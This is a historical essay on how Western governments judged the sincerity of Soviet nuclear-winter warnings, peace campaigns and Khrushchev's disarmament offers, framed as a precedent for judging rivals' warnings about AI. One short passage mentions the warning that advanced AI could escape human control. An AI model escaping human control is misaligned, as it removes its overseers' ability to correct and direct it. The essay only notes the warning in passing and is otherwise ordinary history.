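# Nuclear winter and Cold War disarmament appeals as precedents for reading a rival's professed fear of AI

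## What does it mean for a state to profess fear of a catastrophe?

A state professes fear when it says publicly that it fears a catastrophe, whether or not its leaders believe it. From the 1950s to the 1980s, Soviet leaders and scientists warned that nuclear war would destroy civilisation, and they usually coupled the warning with an appeal for disarmament. Western governments had to decide whether the speakers meant it, were seeking an advantage, or both. There were good reasons to be afraid. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that states had built some 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, about 97 per cent of them American, Soviet or Russian.

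On 31 October and 1 November 1983, about 600 people met in a Washington hotel to hear American researchers present the nuclear winter hypothesis, which held that smoke from cities burnt in a nuclear war would block sunlight and sharply cool the Earth. Myers (1984), in *The Long-term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, reported that the climax was a 90-minute live television link with Moscow. Four Soviet scientists took part, including Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, they said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The arresting issue of nuclear warfare*, a reporter who was in the hall wrote that the Soviet and American panellists said a nuclear attack would be suicide for the attacker even if nobody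 fired back.

On 8 December Velikhov repeated the warning at a forum in the US Senate. Vladimir Aleksandrov, who ran the Soviet climate calculations, came with him. The claims then grew stronger. By April 1984 Aleksandrov was writing that a war of 100 megatons would be enough to cause the catastrophe, and that nuclear war of any size meant either extinction or a life below the prehistoric level. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the main American scenario used 5,000.

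The Soviet stockpile kept growing over the same years. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table that the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reposted, gives estimates of 33,952 Soviet warheads in 1982, 35,804 in 1983, 39,197 in 1985 and 45,000 in 1986. The American total stayed close to 24,000.

The warhead count is weaker evidence than it seems that the warnings were a sham. The academicians who gave the warnings did not run the missile factories, and a government that dreads nuclear war will still build weapons if it thinks that only a large arsenal keeps the enemy from starting a war.

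### Four possibilities

A listener in Washington had to find out both whether anyone influential in Moscow believed the warning and why they were voicing it. The answers combine in four ways.

The fear may be sincere, meaning that the people who decide on weapons voice the warning because they believe it. In November 1983 Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, wrote to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a body with an American and a Soviet co-president. He agreed with the doctors that a nuclear war would have "truly devastating consequences". A letter to foreigners is weak evidence of sincerity, but Andropov also sounded alarmed in private. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published a secret talk that he gave in March 1981 to officers of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. He told them he thought the international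 situation was worsening more visibly than at any time since the Second World War. However, an intelligence chief who wants more effort from his officers has a reason to sound alarmed, and fear of an enemy's intentions does not show fear of what one's own weapons would do to the climate.

A state may invent the fear solely to sway opinion abroad, while nobody who decides on its weapons believes the warning. American intelligence agencies leaned some way towards this reading in the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a secret assessment from December 1984. They saw "a wide difference" between what Soviet officials said about nuclear winter in public and what they believed in private, because Soviet scientists admitted errors and large uncertainties to Western colleagues but kept repeating that the effects were certain and severe. This is good evidence that the scientists exaggerated,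 but weak evidence of what the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, believed. The agencies acknowledged that they did not know the leaders' personal views. They guessed that the leaders expected cold and darkness in some regions, on top of the disaster they already assumed nuclear war would bring, but not the end of life on Earth.

A state may also use a sincere fear to its advantage. Andrew Revkin, an American journalist, wrote that Moscow encouraged Aleksandrov to speak in the hope that he would stir up antinuclear feeling. Aleksandrov may still have believed everything he said. At the Senate forum, Velikhov called for a freeze on nuclear weapons as a "first step", which was also the demand of a large American protest movement. In June 1984, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he published an attack on space weapons in the Washington Post, aimed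 at the programme that would become the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's research into defence against ballistic missiles.

Frank von Hippel, an American physicist whose organisation had hosted Velikhov's delegation, thought it wrong to dismiss these men as a propaganda vehicle. In the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), he judged them serious both about arms control and about telling the Soviet public how horrible nuclear war would be. He added that the Soviet leadership was probably "to no small extent affected by its own propaganda". If so, officials can come to feel a fear they first professed for effect. Von Hippel was not a neutral witness, but he conceded that joint discussions dwelt on American weapons because the Soviet side published almost nothing about its own, and that this lent tacit support to Moscow's claim that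 it only ever responded to American moves.

Finally, part of a state may hold the fear while other parts do not. While Leonid Brezhnev still led the Soviet Union, one of his official physicians, Yevgeni Chazov, asked how doctors could dispel the notion that anyone would survive a nuclear war. Time's *A new international campaign against nuclear war* noted that this conflicted with some statements by other Soviet officials. Sakharov, the physicist and Nobel peace laureate, is an extreme case. He wrote an open letter to an American colleague on the danger of thermonuclear war while in internal exile in Gorky. His warning expressed a Soviet fear, but it was clearly not part of a state campaign, since the state had banished him.

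### Who decided what in Moscow

If only part of a state is afraid, the listener needs to know what that part can decide.

The Politburo made the final decisions on weapons programmes, negotiating positions and major disarmament proposals. In 1983 its members included Andropov, the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and the defence minister Dmitry Ustinov. The General Staff planned for nuclear war. The American agencies assumed that its planners would at least want to know whether their own strikes would freeze the Soviet Union, but as of December 1984 the agencies had noticed no significant Soviet military interest in nuclear winter.

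The KGB gathered foreign intelligence and ran covert influence campaigns. *What's Old Is New Again*, a history of Soviet disinformation in the Texas National Security Review, describes how officers stationed abroad proposed subjects for these campaigns, which KGB headquarters approved together with the Propaganda Department and the International Department of the party's Central Committee. The International Department also dealt with foreign communist parties and friendly peace movements. Service A, the KGB unit that specialised in this work, grew from about 50 officers at headquarters in 1975 to about 80 in 1985, but in April 1982 Andropov made such work the duty of every foreign intelligence officer, about 15,000 people.

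The Academy of Sciences decided none of these things, but it had research institutes, foreign contacts and, through a few senior members, access to the leadership. Velikhov said that he had briefed Gromyko, Ustinov and the former chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, on nuclear winter. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he recalled that he went to Sergei Akhromeev, then a senior general on the General Staff, and that together they secured the halt to anti-satellite weapon tests that Andropov declared in August 1983. He also credited Soviet scientists, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, with persuading the leadership to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s.

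All three claims come from the man they flatter. There is also evidence on the other side. The American agencies reported that Soviet scientists had wanted joint experiments with the West and that someone higher up had apparently refused. Foreigners could not tell how much influence the academicians had. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021), the American scientists hoped that their Soviet partners were influential, but learned only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 that Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev were advising him.

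### Chronology

- 1950: A Soviet-backed peace congress, soon to become the World Peace Council, issues the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for an outright ban on atomic weapons.
- 1954: In March the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, says that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Within weeks he retreats to the older doctrine that it would finish off capitalism.
- 1959: Nikita Khrushchev proposes general and complete disarmament to the United Nations: all states would abolish their armed forces and weapons, apart from what internal order requires.
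- 1983: Reagan announces his missile defence programme in March. Soviet scientists join the nuclear winter debate in the autumn. In December the journal Science publishes the American study that named the phenomenon, known as TTAPS after its authors Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan.
- 1986: In January Gorbachev proposes to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In October he and Reagan discuss abolition at Reykjavik and part without agreement, chiefly because of SDI.
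- 1987: The two leaders sign a treaty that eliminates their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Moscow accepts on-site inspection, that is, foreign inspectors on Soviet territory.
- 1991: The two states sign a treaty cutting their long-range nuclear forces, and in December the Soviet Union dissolves. Some of its archives open, and former officials begin to talk more freely.

### The vocabulary of suspicion

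Western officials already had terms they could apply to these appeals. "Active measures" was the Soviet name for covert and semi-covert operations to influence foreign opinion and policy through forgery, front organisations and planted stories, such as the KGB's false claim that the US government had created the AIDS virus. A front organisation presents itself as independent while a government or party directs or finances it, as Moscow did with the World Peace Council.

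A peace offensive is a coordinated campaign of disarmament proposals and appeals meant to win foreign support and constrain a rival. Most of it happens in the open. In March 1982, for instance, Brezhnev suspended the deployment of new SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe but left those already deployed in place. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* reported that the suspension would last until the two sides reached an agreement or NATO began to install its own 572 new missiles.

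In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that places no burden on the speaker, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. The Soviet pledge of June 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first is close to a pure case, because a government planning to strike first would have made the same promise. A costly signal is an act that is easier for a sincere state to bear than for an insincere one, so it gives some evidence of sincerity.

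The halt to anti-satellite tests in August 1983 comes closer to that. The Soviet Union had such a weapon and stopped testing it without any matching American declaration. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*, Velikhov said the halt had held for almost three years. But the example is ambiguous, because Moscow badly wanted to keep American weapons out of space, and Velikhov noted with satisfaction that Congress later denied money for them. A purely tactical government might also have thought the halt worthwhile.

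### Two errors and their costs

A government that hears a rival profess fear can trust a false profession, or it can dismiss a true one.

Misplaced trust can lead a state to give up real bargaining power for nothing more than a speech, as the West would have done had NATO cancelled its 572 missiles, or Reagan his defence programme, because of a fear that nobody in the Politburo felt. The harm from misplaced suspicion is harder to see, because it includes treaties that are never made. Both sides go on arming against each other's precautions, and in a crisis one of them may mistake real alarm for pretence. Eight US senators who visited the Soviet Union in August 1983 had this in mind when they opened their report (U.S. Senate, 1983) with a remark by Lord Grey, Britain's foreign minister at the outbreak of the First World War, that nations are always making mistakes because they do not understand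 each other's psychology.

How sure a government should be before it acts on a rival's professed fear depends on how much harm it would do to trust a liar compared with rebuffing an honest rival. If trusting a liar would do nine times as much harm, trust makes sense only above 90 per cent confidence. If both errors would do equal harm, it makes sense above 50 per cent. Inspection lowers the confidence needed, because a government that can catch cheating early loses less by trusting a liar.

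Readers can also mistake a judgment about the speaker's sincerity for a judgment about the danger. The American assessment of December 1984 covered what Soviet leaders thought of nuclear winter and how they were exploiting it, but expressly left open whether the hypothesis was correct, which was reasonable for an intelligence report. A reader who came away sure that Moscow was insincere had therefore learned nothing about what burning cities would do to the climate, and any effects could have reached American cities and harvests too.

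The question has returned with artificial intelligence. Governments and companies now warn publicly that advanced AI could escape human control, but they keep building it. A government that hears this warning from its main rival must judge whether the rival wants limits that bind both countries or only wants its competitor to slow down.

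## How did Soviet peace campaigns work, and how much did Moscow control?

Moscow tightly controlled its own peace organisations but never controlled the mass movements of Western Europe and America. Committees and small parties that took Soviet or East German guidance worked inside the Western movements, and historians still argue about how much these groups achieved. When citizens marched under slogans close to Moscow's, a Western government had to decide whether they were expressing their own fear or Moscow's.

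### From a decision in Moscow to a hall in Krefeld

The World Peace Council was at the centre of the official network. It grew out of the peace congresses of the late 1940s. Its first president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist and Nobel-winning scientist. The Council worked through national committees, such as the Soviet Committee for the Defence of Peace and the Peace Council of East Germany, which looked like citizens' associations but followed their governments. Western communist parties and their allied organisations carried the campaigns to people who would not have joined a communist body.

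The cost of the peace campaigns is hard to determine. *What's Old Is New Again* reports a conservative 1980 American estimate of $3 billion for Soviet active measures, but that term covered everything from open propaganda to assassination.

The campaign against NATO's missiles is the best documented. In October 1979, two months before NATO decided to deploy them, the Secretariat of the Soviet party's Central Committee adopted a set of propaganda measures on arms in Europe. In April 1980 the Central Committee secretaries, including Mikhail Gorbachev, approved an instruction to stir up more public opposition to the missiles, and the Politburo ratified it.

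Guidance then passed to friendly organisations abroad. Early in 1980 a delegation from the German Peace Union, a West German party, went to Moscow to meet the Soviet Committee for the Defence of Peace, and further delegations travelled to East Germany. East German envoys and West German communists had founded the party in 1960, and East Germany's ruling party financed it. It won few votes, and the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, describes it as largely isolated in West German politics because it argued for East Germany's right to exist.

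The next step was to find Western voices with a better reputation. In the spring of 1980 the Peace Union rented a hall in the town of Krefeld for a forum on nuclear war, although its board did not formally decide to hold one until September. The board also approved an appeal. Soon afterwards a left-wing journal printed nearly the same text, presenting it as the spontaneous initiative of a few public figures, among them Martin Niemöller, a Protestant pastor whom the Nazis had imprisoned. By November the organiser, Josef Weber, had recruited Gert Bastian, a general who had just left the army, and Petra Kelly, a leader of the new Green Party. About a thousand invited guests attended the forum, which launched the Krefeld Appeal. The appeal called on the West German government to withdraw its consent to the missiles but made no demands of Moscow.

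Soviet and East German newspapers could then report the Western signatures and marches as proof that ordinary people there saw the danger as Moscow did. Eastern intelligence services spread false stories in a similar way. Laszlo Szabo, a Hungarian officer who defected, told the US Congress that his service would get an item into "some little paper somewhere" and then have it republished everywhere. Most people who signed the Krefeld Appeal, by contrast, believed what they were signing.

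### The Stockholm Appeal, 1950

The Stockholm Appeal, the first and crudest of the great campaigns, called for an unconditional ban on atomic weapons under strict international control and declared that the first government to use them would be committing a crime against humanity. The organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. Nobody could audit the total, and it included nearly the whole adult population of the Soviet Union, where refusing to sign was unsafe. In France and Italy, which had large communist parties, millions signed more freely.

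The difference between the two arsenals explains much of the Western reaction. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only the year before and had very few, while the United States had enough to base a war plan on. NATO relied on the American stockpile to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, so a ban would have removed the main American advantage and left the main Soviet one intact. The wording about first use also favored the Soviet Union, since the side with the weaker army might need to use the bomb first. In June, while volunteers were still collecting signatures, North Korea invaded the South with Soviet support.

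This makes the appeal poor evidence about what Stalin feared, because a ruler would have sponsored it whether he dreaded American bombs or merely wanted to disarm his rival. The signatures are better evidence of what the signatories feared, since five years after Hiroshima people in France could fear atomic war without instructions from Moscow.

### The neutron bomb, 1977–78

The neutron bomb was a nuclear warhead designed to release less blast and heat and kill mainly by radiation. American planners wanted it for use against Soviet tank armies. They had concluded that the existing warheads in Europe were too powerful to use in battle, so the threat to use them was becoming less credible.

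The controversy began in the West. *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann, 2012) traces it to a leak in the Washington Post in June 1977. The following month Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat, attacked the weapon in his party's newspaper, arguing that morals mattered more than alliance solidarity and that using nuclear weapons would end both German states. To many West Germans, including some of the main figures in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government, the new warhead suggested that Washington was prepared to fight a nuclear war on their soil.

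Moscow and its allies took up the theme on a large scale. The CIA later estimated Soviet support for the campaign at $100 million. The method matches how Ladislav Bittman, a disinformation officer who defected from the Soviet bloc, described his own work. He said he looked for existing divisions and widened them, and never tried to build a big lie out of nothing. He aimed at what he called "the agnostic middle" and left committed opponents alone.

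In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter put off production of the neutron bomb. Gerhard Wettig, a German specialist on Soviet foreign policy, argues in *Die letzte sowjetische Offensive im Kalten Krieg* that Soviet leaders took this as proof that public pressure could make the West give way, and that it became their model for the next campaign. He is probably right about the lesson they drew. It is less clear that the lesson was correct, because Carter had his own doubts about the weapon and no European government was eager to ask for it in public. Nobody can say how much of that reluctance was due to Soviet money, since Bahr and the Washington Post had supplied the argument against the weapon without being paid to.

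### NATO's missiles, 1979–83

In December 1979 NATO adopted its "dual-track" decision, offering Moscow talks about the Soviet SS-20s and saying it would deploy its own missiles after four years if the talks failed. The protests that followed were far larger than any in 1977. About 300,000 people rallied in Bonn on 10 October 1981, and about a million marched in four West German cities in October 1983.

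The East German files, which opened after 1989, show how the subsidies worked. The Committee for Peace, Disarmament and Co-operation, founded in 1974 to bring communists and non-communists together, had no proper statutes and published no accounts. The East German ruling party installed and paid the committee's two leading officials, who were listed as editors at a Cologne publishing house. The publisher gave the committee free offices, and a printing firm owned by East Germany's foreign-currency trading organisation printed its material cheaply. An East Berlin institute also commissioned a committee member, Gerhard Kade, to write a book dismissing the Soviet threat as a lie. Kade turned out to have been an informer for the Stasi, the East German secret police.

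Weber managed the Krefeld Appeal's signature lists and bank account from the German Peace Union's headquarters in Cologne. No outsider could inspect the lists, and when the head of an organisation signed, the organisers appear to have counted all its members as signatories.

All this confirms that East Berlin was paying for parts of the West German peace movement, a claim that some people in the 1980s called a smear. But the subsidies went to organisations close to the West German Communist Party, and these were a minority of the nearly 700 groups that supported the Bonn rally of 1981.

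The campaign also failed to stop the missiles. The Christian Democrats, who firmly supported them, won the March 1983 election at the height of the protests. The historian Gassert counts 37 times that the Bundestag, the West German parliament, dealt with the dual-track decision before it approved the deployment of 108 Pershing II and 96 cruise missiles on 22 November.

### What historians dispute

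Wettig's case that Moscow strongly steered the peace campaigns rests mainly on Soviet and East German documents. In his account, the Soviet party worked out a plan for political struggle inside Western countries after a 1969 conference of communist parties. Officials treated its guidelines as orders, though many in the West had taken them for ideological rhetoric. From 1978 to 1983, the Soviet leadership set the line at Warsaw Pact meetings and conferences of party secretaries, and the East German Peace Council and other intermediaries organised the campaign in West Germany.

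Wettig writes that the communists never dominated the protest groups but influenced them at important junctures. His best example is the groups' agreement, which he attributes to communist influence, to act only on what all of them accepted. This rule gave the communists a veto, kept out people who wanted to work with the peace opposition in Eastern Europe, and directed almost all of the protest at NATO.

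Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann, two historians then at Sheffield, accept Wettig's archival findings but reject many of his conclusions. They point out that the movement was growing before the dual-track decision. Conservative villagers at Wyhl, near the French border, occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor in the mid-1970s, and fear of radiation linked such protests to nuclear weapons. Protestants in Württemberg started a group called Living Without Armaments after a 1975 world church congress in Nairobi, and about 25,000 people had signed its pledge by 1983.

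They also look at what the protesters thought. Some trade unionists mainly objected that the arms race wasted money that poor countries needed. Others blamed the rivalry of the two blocs and wanted people on both sides to make peace from below. Christian groups feared that humanity would destroy itself, whichever government was at fault. In surveys of the wider public, majorities thought that American policy made war more likely, but majorities also held both superpowers equally responsible for the arms race. The second view was not the Soviet line, so a public that had learned its opinions from Moscow would be unlikely to hold it.

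The fear also extended beyond the left. General Wolfgang Altenburg, who supported the missiles and became West Germany's top soldier in 1983, said in 1981 that he often felt so sick and depressed that he became a burden to his family.

Lawrence Wittner, the American author of a three-volume history of the world movement against nuclear weapons, goes further in the same direction, treating the World Peace Council as separate from the independent groups and mostly in conflict with them. Nehring and Ziemann criticize him too, arguing that a history that sets the communists aside cannot explain why so many non-communists knowingly chose to work with them. They say activists such as Kelly wanted to overcome the Cold War at home and saw co-operation with communists as a way to do it.

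The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nehring and Ziemann acknowledge in a note that Wettig wrote in English that the movement as a whole "was never communist-controlled". They still disagree, mostly about how far the communists shaped the movement's demands, and each side's evidence on this has a gap.

Wettig's documents are good evidence of what officials ordered and paid for, but weaker evidence of the results, since officials who reported on a campaign had every reason to claim success. His account suggests that the leadership was misled. The Kremlin expected "peace forces" to take over when Schmidt fell, and after Helmut Kohl's victory in 1983 it still thought that resistance would stop the deployment. Some claims about individuals also rest on thin evidence. Nehring and Ziemann quote Wettig's view that Weber "probably had a direct line to Moscow", an inference based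 partly on the Order of Lenin that Weber later received.

Wettig also says that Italy and France stayed quiet because their communist parties, at odds with Moscow, gave the protests no money or organisation. This would be strong evidence if it were true, but very large crowds marched against the missiles in Rome in 1981 and 1983. France was quiet, but NATO did not plan to put any of the missiles there.

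Nehring and Ziemann's surveys have the opposite weakness, since they show why people marched but little about who chose the demands in committee. Organisations close to the Communist Party could form a majority on the movement's coordinating committee if one counts the main pacifist society among them, though it had many non-communist members. Even Udo Baron, a historian who generally stresses communist influence, concludes that the party could not force its policies on the movement.

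Moscow most likely helped to keep Soviet missiles off the protesters' list of demands but did not create the protests. Even that may overstate its influence. A consensus rule gives every group a veto, so Greens and Protestants could have blocked one-sided appeals had they cared to, and West Germans had an ordinary reason to direct their protests at Bonn, because it was the government they could vote out. Nehring and Ziemann themselves find a stronger communist effect in Britain, where most of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament declined to seek out independent peace groups in Eastern Europe. Nehring and Ziemann attribute this to the campaign's traditional Marxists and Communist Party members.

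### The American freeze

In the United States the same suspicion led to official inquiries. The nuclear freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, had drafted the proposal, and by autumn 1982 it was on the ballot in several states. Reagan said people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest citizens, and in November he claimed that foreign agents had been sent to help start and sustain the movement.

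The House Intelligence Committee took evidence from the CIA and the FBI that year. Its chairman, Edward Boland, said the hearings produced no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the freeze movement. The FBI's report, made public in 1983, described Soviet officers and American communists trying to make contacts and influence the movement's positions, but concluded that they had not gained a dominant role in the movement and did not control it.

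Soviet agents were therefore trying to influence the peace movement, as Reagan said, but they had achieved less than he claimed. The FBI's conclusion deserves particular weight because its agents watched Soviet officers in the United States, had informers in the American Communist Party, and worked for a president who would have welcomed the opposite finding.

### Peace activists in the East

The Soviet authorities suppressed independent peace activists at home. In June 1982 a small circle in Moscow, including the artist Sergei Batovrin, founded the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, which became known as the Moscow Trust Group. Its members proposed exchanges and direct contacts between ordinary Soviet and American citizens. They addressed both governments alike and did not denounce Soviet policy. The police cut off their telephones and confined them to their flats, courts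 jailed some of them, and doctors held Batovrin for a time in a psychiatric hospital.

East Germany behaved in much the same way. In January 1982 Robert Havemann, a socialist dissident, and Rainer Eppelmann, a Protestant minister, issued the Berlin Appeal, which called for a less militarised East Germany and an end to the confrontation between the blocs. More than 2,000 people signed it, according to dissidenten.eu, a website on opposition in the Eastern bloc. In May 1983 Kelly and other Green members of parliament unfurled banners in East Berlin calling for disarmament "in East and West". The police confiscated the banners and sent the visitors back.

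According to Sørensen (2016), East Germany at first saw the Danish peace movement as a possible ally against Western armament. It later classed one of the movement's organisations, No to Nuclear Weapons, among "hostile-negative" forces, partly because a member had contacted independent East German peace groups.

The Soviet state broke up independent groups of every kind, and would have broken up this one even if every member of the Politburo had deeply feared nuclear war. The arrests therefore don't show that the official fear was a pretence. They are better evidence that the authorities wanted Western voters to act on the fear by pressing their governments to give up weapons, but didn't want Soviet citizens to do the same.

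## Were Khrushchev's disarmament offers sincere?

A government risks more by making a formal proposal than by backing a petition, because its rival may accept the proposal. Between 1955 and 1963 the Soviet government, increasingly under Nikita Khrushchev, made a series of formal disarmament proposals. On balance, Khrushchev seems to have wanted a cheaper and safer rivalry with the West, and he would probably have accepted limited agreements to get it. There is much less evidence that he expected to carry out the abolition of armies that he proposed to the United Nations.

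### The offer of 10 May 1955

For years Moscow had demanded an immediate ban on nuclear weapons without agreeing to any serious means of verifying it. It dropped that demand in September 1954, six months after Malenkov warned that a new world war would end civilisation. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes how Moscow revived the demand in February 1955, dropped it again in March, and on 10 May accepted much of what the West had been asking for.

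The Soviets accepted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. They agreed that nuclear weapons would be eliminated only after most of the cuts in conventional forces, and that a single inspectorate with growing powers would supervise the process. Their plan had two one-year stages. It included a ban on nuclear tests, which no great power had proposed before, and required all foreign bases to close in 1956 and 1957.

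In the passage on control, Moscow admitted that a state could hide nuclear weapons from any inspector, so a treaty that relied on inspection "would create a false sense of security". Countries also distrusted each other too much to open their vital factories. Moscow therefore suggested that inspectors begin at fixed posts in ports, at railway junctions and airfields, and on main roads, where they could spot preparations for a surprise attack. Wider access would come in the second stage. The Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would deal with violations.

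The French delegate, Jules Moch, said "the whole thing looks too good to be true", and his Western colleagues also welcomed the move. Eight days later the West adjourned the talks, over Soviet protests, to wait for a summit in Geneva.

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a revised plan that dropped the two-year timetable and the closure of foreign bases. But he added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the armies of smaller states, which would have ruled out West Germany's planned force of 500,000. The Western leaders hardly discussed his plan. President Dwight Eisenhower instead proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. In September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position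 his government had taken before the summit, so the United States no longer stood by terms that the Soviet Union had just accepted.

The British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, defended the West's position in the House of Commons by saying that it had offered those terms only as part of an agreement with effective control, which Moscow had not accepted (Hansard, 1955). He described the Soviet plan fairly, but the episode also gave Moscow a reason to doubt Western sincerity.

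Open Skies would have made a surprise attack harder to prepare. It would also have given the Americans much more new information than it gave the Soviets, who could already learn a great deal about the United States from public maps and newspapers. This intelligence was part of the plan's appeal for the Americans. In *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957), Stassen listed "a beginning of the opening up of the Soviet Union" among the aims of the disarmament talks.

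In November 1956, Moscow made a counteroffer of aerial photography over a zone extending 800 kilometres on each side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. This would have exposed much of NATO's defences but little Soviet territory. The Americans proposed moving the zone east and adding another in the Far East. Moscow agreed in principle but redrew both zones to cover more American bases.

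Soviet behaviour in 1955 suggests that the disarmament offers were more than a publicity stunt. Propagandists could have made much of the American reservation, yet the newspaper of the Cominform, the Soviet-led league of communist parties, barely mentioned it, and then only in late November and December. The World Peace Council postponed its May meeting to June, apparently to find a line that fitted the new proposals, which included an admission that bombs can be hidden and so were hard to turn into a slogan. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow held back so as not to antagonise the moderates in Western governments whom it hoped to win over. This restraint is good evidence that Moscow wanted better relations. It also wanted to stop or limit West Germany's imminent rearmament within NATO.

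### General and complete disarmament, 1959

On 18 September 1959 Khrushchev told the United Nations that all states should disarm completely within four years, abolishing their armies, navies, air forces, general staffs and war ministries. A Soviet declaration of November 1956 had already looked forward to a world in which states kept only a militia for internal security and border protection, yet Time's *The United Nations* remarked that nobody had anticipated "just how fantastic Khrushchev's proposals would be".

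The plan had three stages. In the first, according to the United Nations record, the Soviet Union, the United States and China would each reduce their forces to 1.7 million men, and Britain and France to 650,000. In the second, states would disband their remaining forces and give up foreign bases. Only in the third stage would they destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles. Inspectors would get powers to match each stage, and full access once disarmament was complete.

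The American and British foreign ministers had stated their own terms the day before. Papers Past's *British Plan* reports that the American, Christian Herter, said inspection remained the key to any agreement. In June 1960 Moscow offered a revised plan that would first destroy the means of delivering nuclear weapons, and some people at the United Nations thought it a real step towards the West. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks later that month.

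Less than three months after the speech, Khrushchev discussed his motives privately in *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev* (1959), which he sent to the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, on 8 December. He was pleased that even "reactionary circles" could not simply reject his proposal. He expected it to get lost in a "labyrinth" at the coming ten-nation talks, and wanted to keep the initiative by cutting Soviet forces unilaterally. He also wrote of the Soviet Union that "we cannot remain without an army right now and don't want to".

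Khrushchev was writing about a unilateral cut, so the remark does not contradict a plan for everyone to disarm. Still, in the note he treats general disarmament as a political success to build on. He spent several paragraphs on militias, officer training and the airlift of divisions to Germany, and none on how the Soviet Union would manage if the West accepted his plan.

### Arms destroyed and arms retained

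The long argument about inspection came down to whether inspectors could check the weapons a state kept. Washington wanted them to, while Moscow would only let them watch the state destroy the weapons it had promised to destroy.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and agrees to scrap 400. Inspectors can count the 400 as they are scrapped, but they cannot tell whether 600 remain or 900. John McCloy, President John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, raised this problem with Khrushchev on 26 July 1961. According to the Soviet minutes, the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he asked how anyone could know what remained after subtracting a quantity *b* from a level *a* if nobody knew *a*. The problem would get worse as disarmament went on, because a single hidden bomb would give its owner enormous power over a disarmed world.

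Khrushchev replied that no inspector could find every hidden bomb. He proposed destroying the missiles, aircraft, submarines and bases that could deliver bombs, and said the bombs would then not matter. McCloy objected that a state could hide missiles in forests and mountains too, or build three new factories in place of three it had destroyed.

The next day Khrushchev said he feared that a rival could use inspections to learn where the missiles were and then abandon the treaty. If inspectors arrived before disarmament began, he said in the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), their work would be "nothing other than intelligence". He therefore wanted inspectors to check each stage's obligations thoroughly, but nothing beyond them. He would accept inspectors at railway junctions, highways, ports and airfields, but not near missiles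 while the United States kept bases abroad. Once all weapons were gone, inspectors could go anywhere, because there would be nothing left to spy on.

Both men had a point. If a government cannot check what weapons its rival has kept, it may disarm while the rival cheats. But revealing its own weapons at the start may give the rival a list of targets.

The two sides nearly hid the disagreement in the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, which Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent to the United Nations on 20 September. They agreed that inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places" necessary for verification, and that there would be "firm assurance" that all parties were honouring their obligations. An American could argue that such assurance required checks on the arms each state had kept. But they also agreed that the extent of control would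 depend on the measures under way in each stage, which was Khrushchev's position.

The American draft had contained one more sentence, requiring inspectors to verify that retained forces stayed within the agreed levels. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet negotiator, accepted everything in the draft except that sentence. McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, advised Washington to drop it and restate the demand in a separate letter. McCloy sent the letter on 20 September, and Zorin replied the same day that Moscow accepted control over disarmament but not over armaments.

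### The test ban

A ban on nuclear tests needed much less inspection than general disarmament, so it is a better guide to what Moscow would accept. Seismographs could detect underground tremors but could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit a number of suspicious sites each year.

In July 1961 McCloy complained that Moscow would accept only "an insignificant number" of inspection visits. Khrushchev thought that roaming inspection teams would be even more useful to American intelligence than overflights. He also insisted on a "troika" of three administrators representing the Western, communist and neutral states, because he blamed the United Nations secretary-general for working against Soviet interests in the Congo. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, McCloy had already concluded in April that Soviet negotiators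 meant "to avoid a prompt conclusion" of the treaty. Khrushchev, for his part, told McCloy that the Americans were playing with Moscow and did not want an agreement. He also assured him that the Soviet Union was not testing in secret, and within weeks it resumed testing openly.

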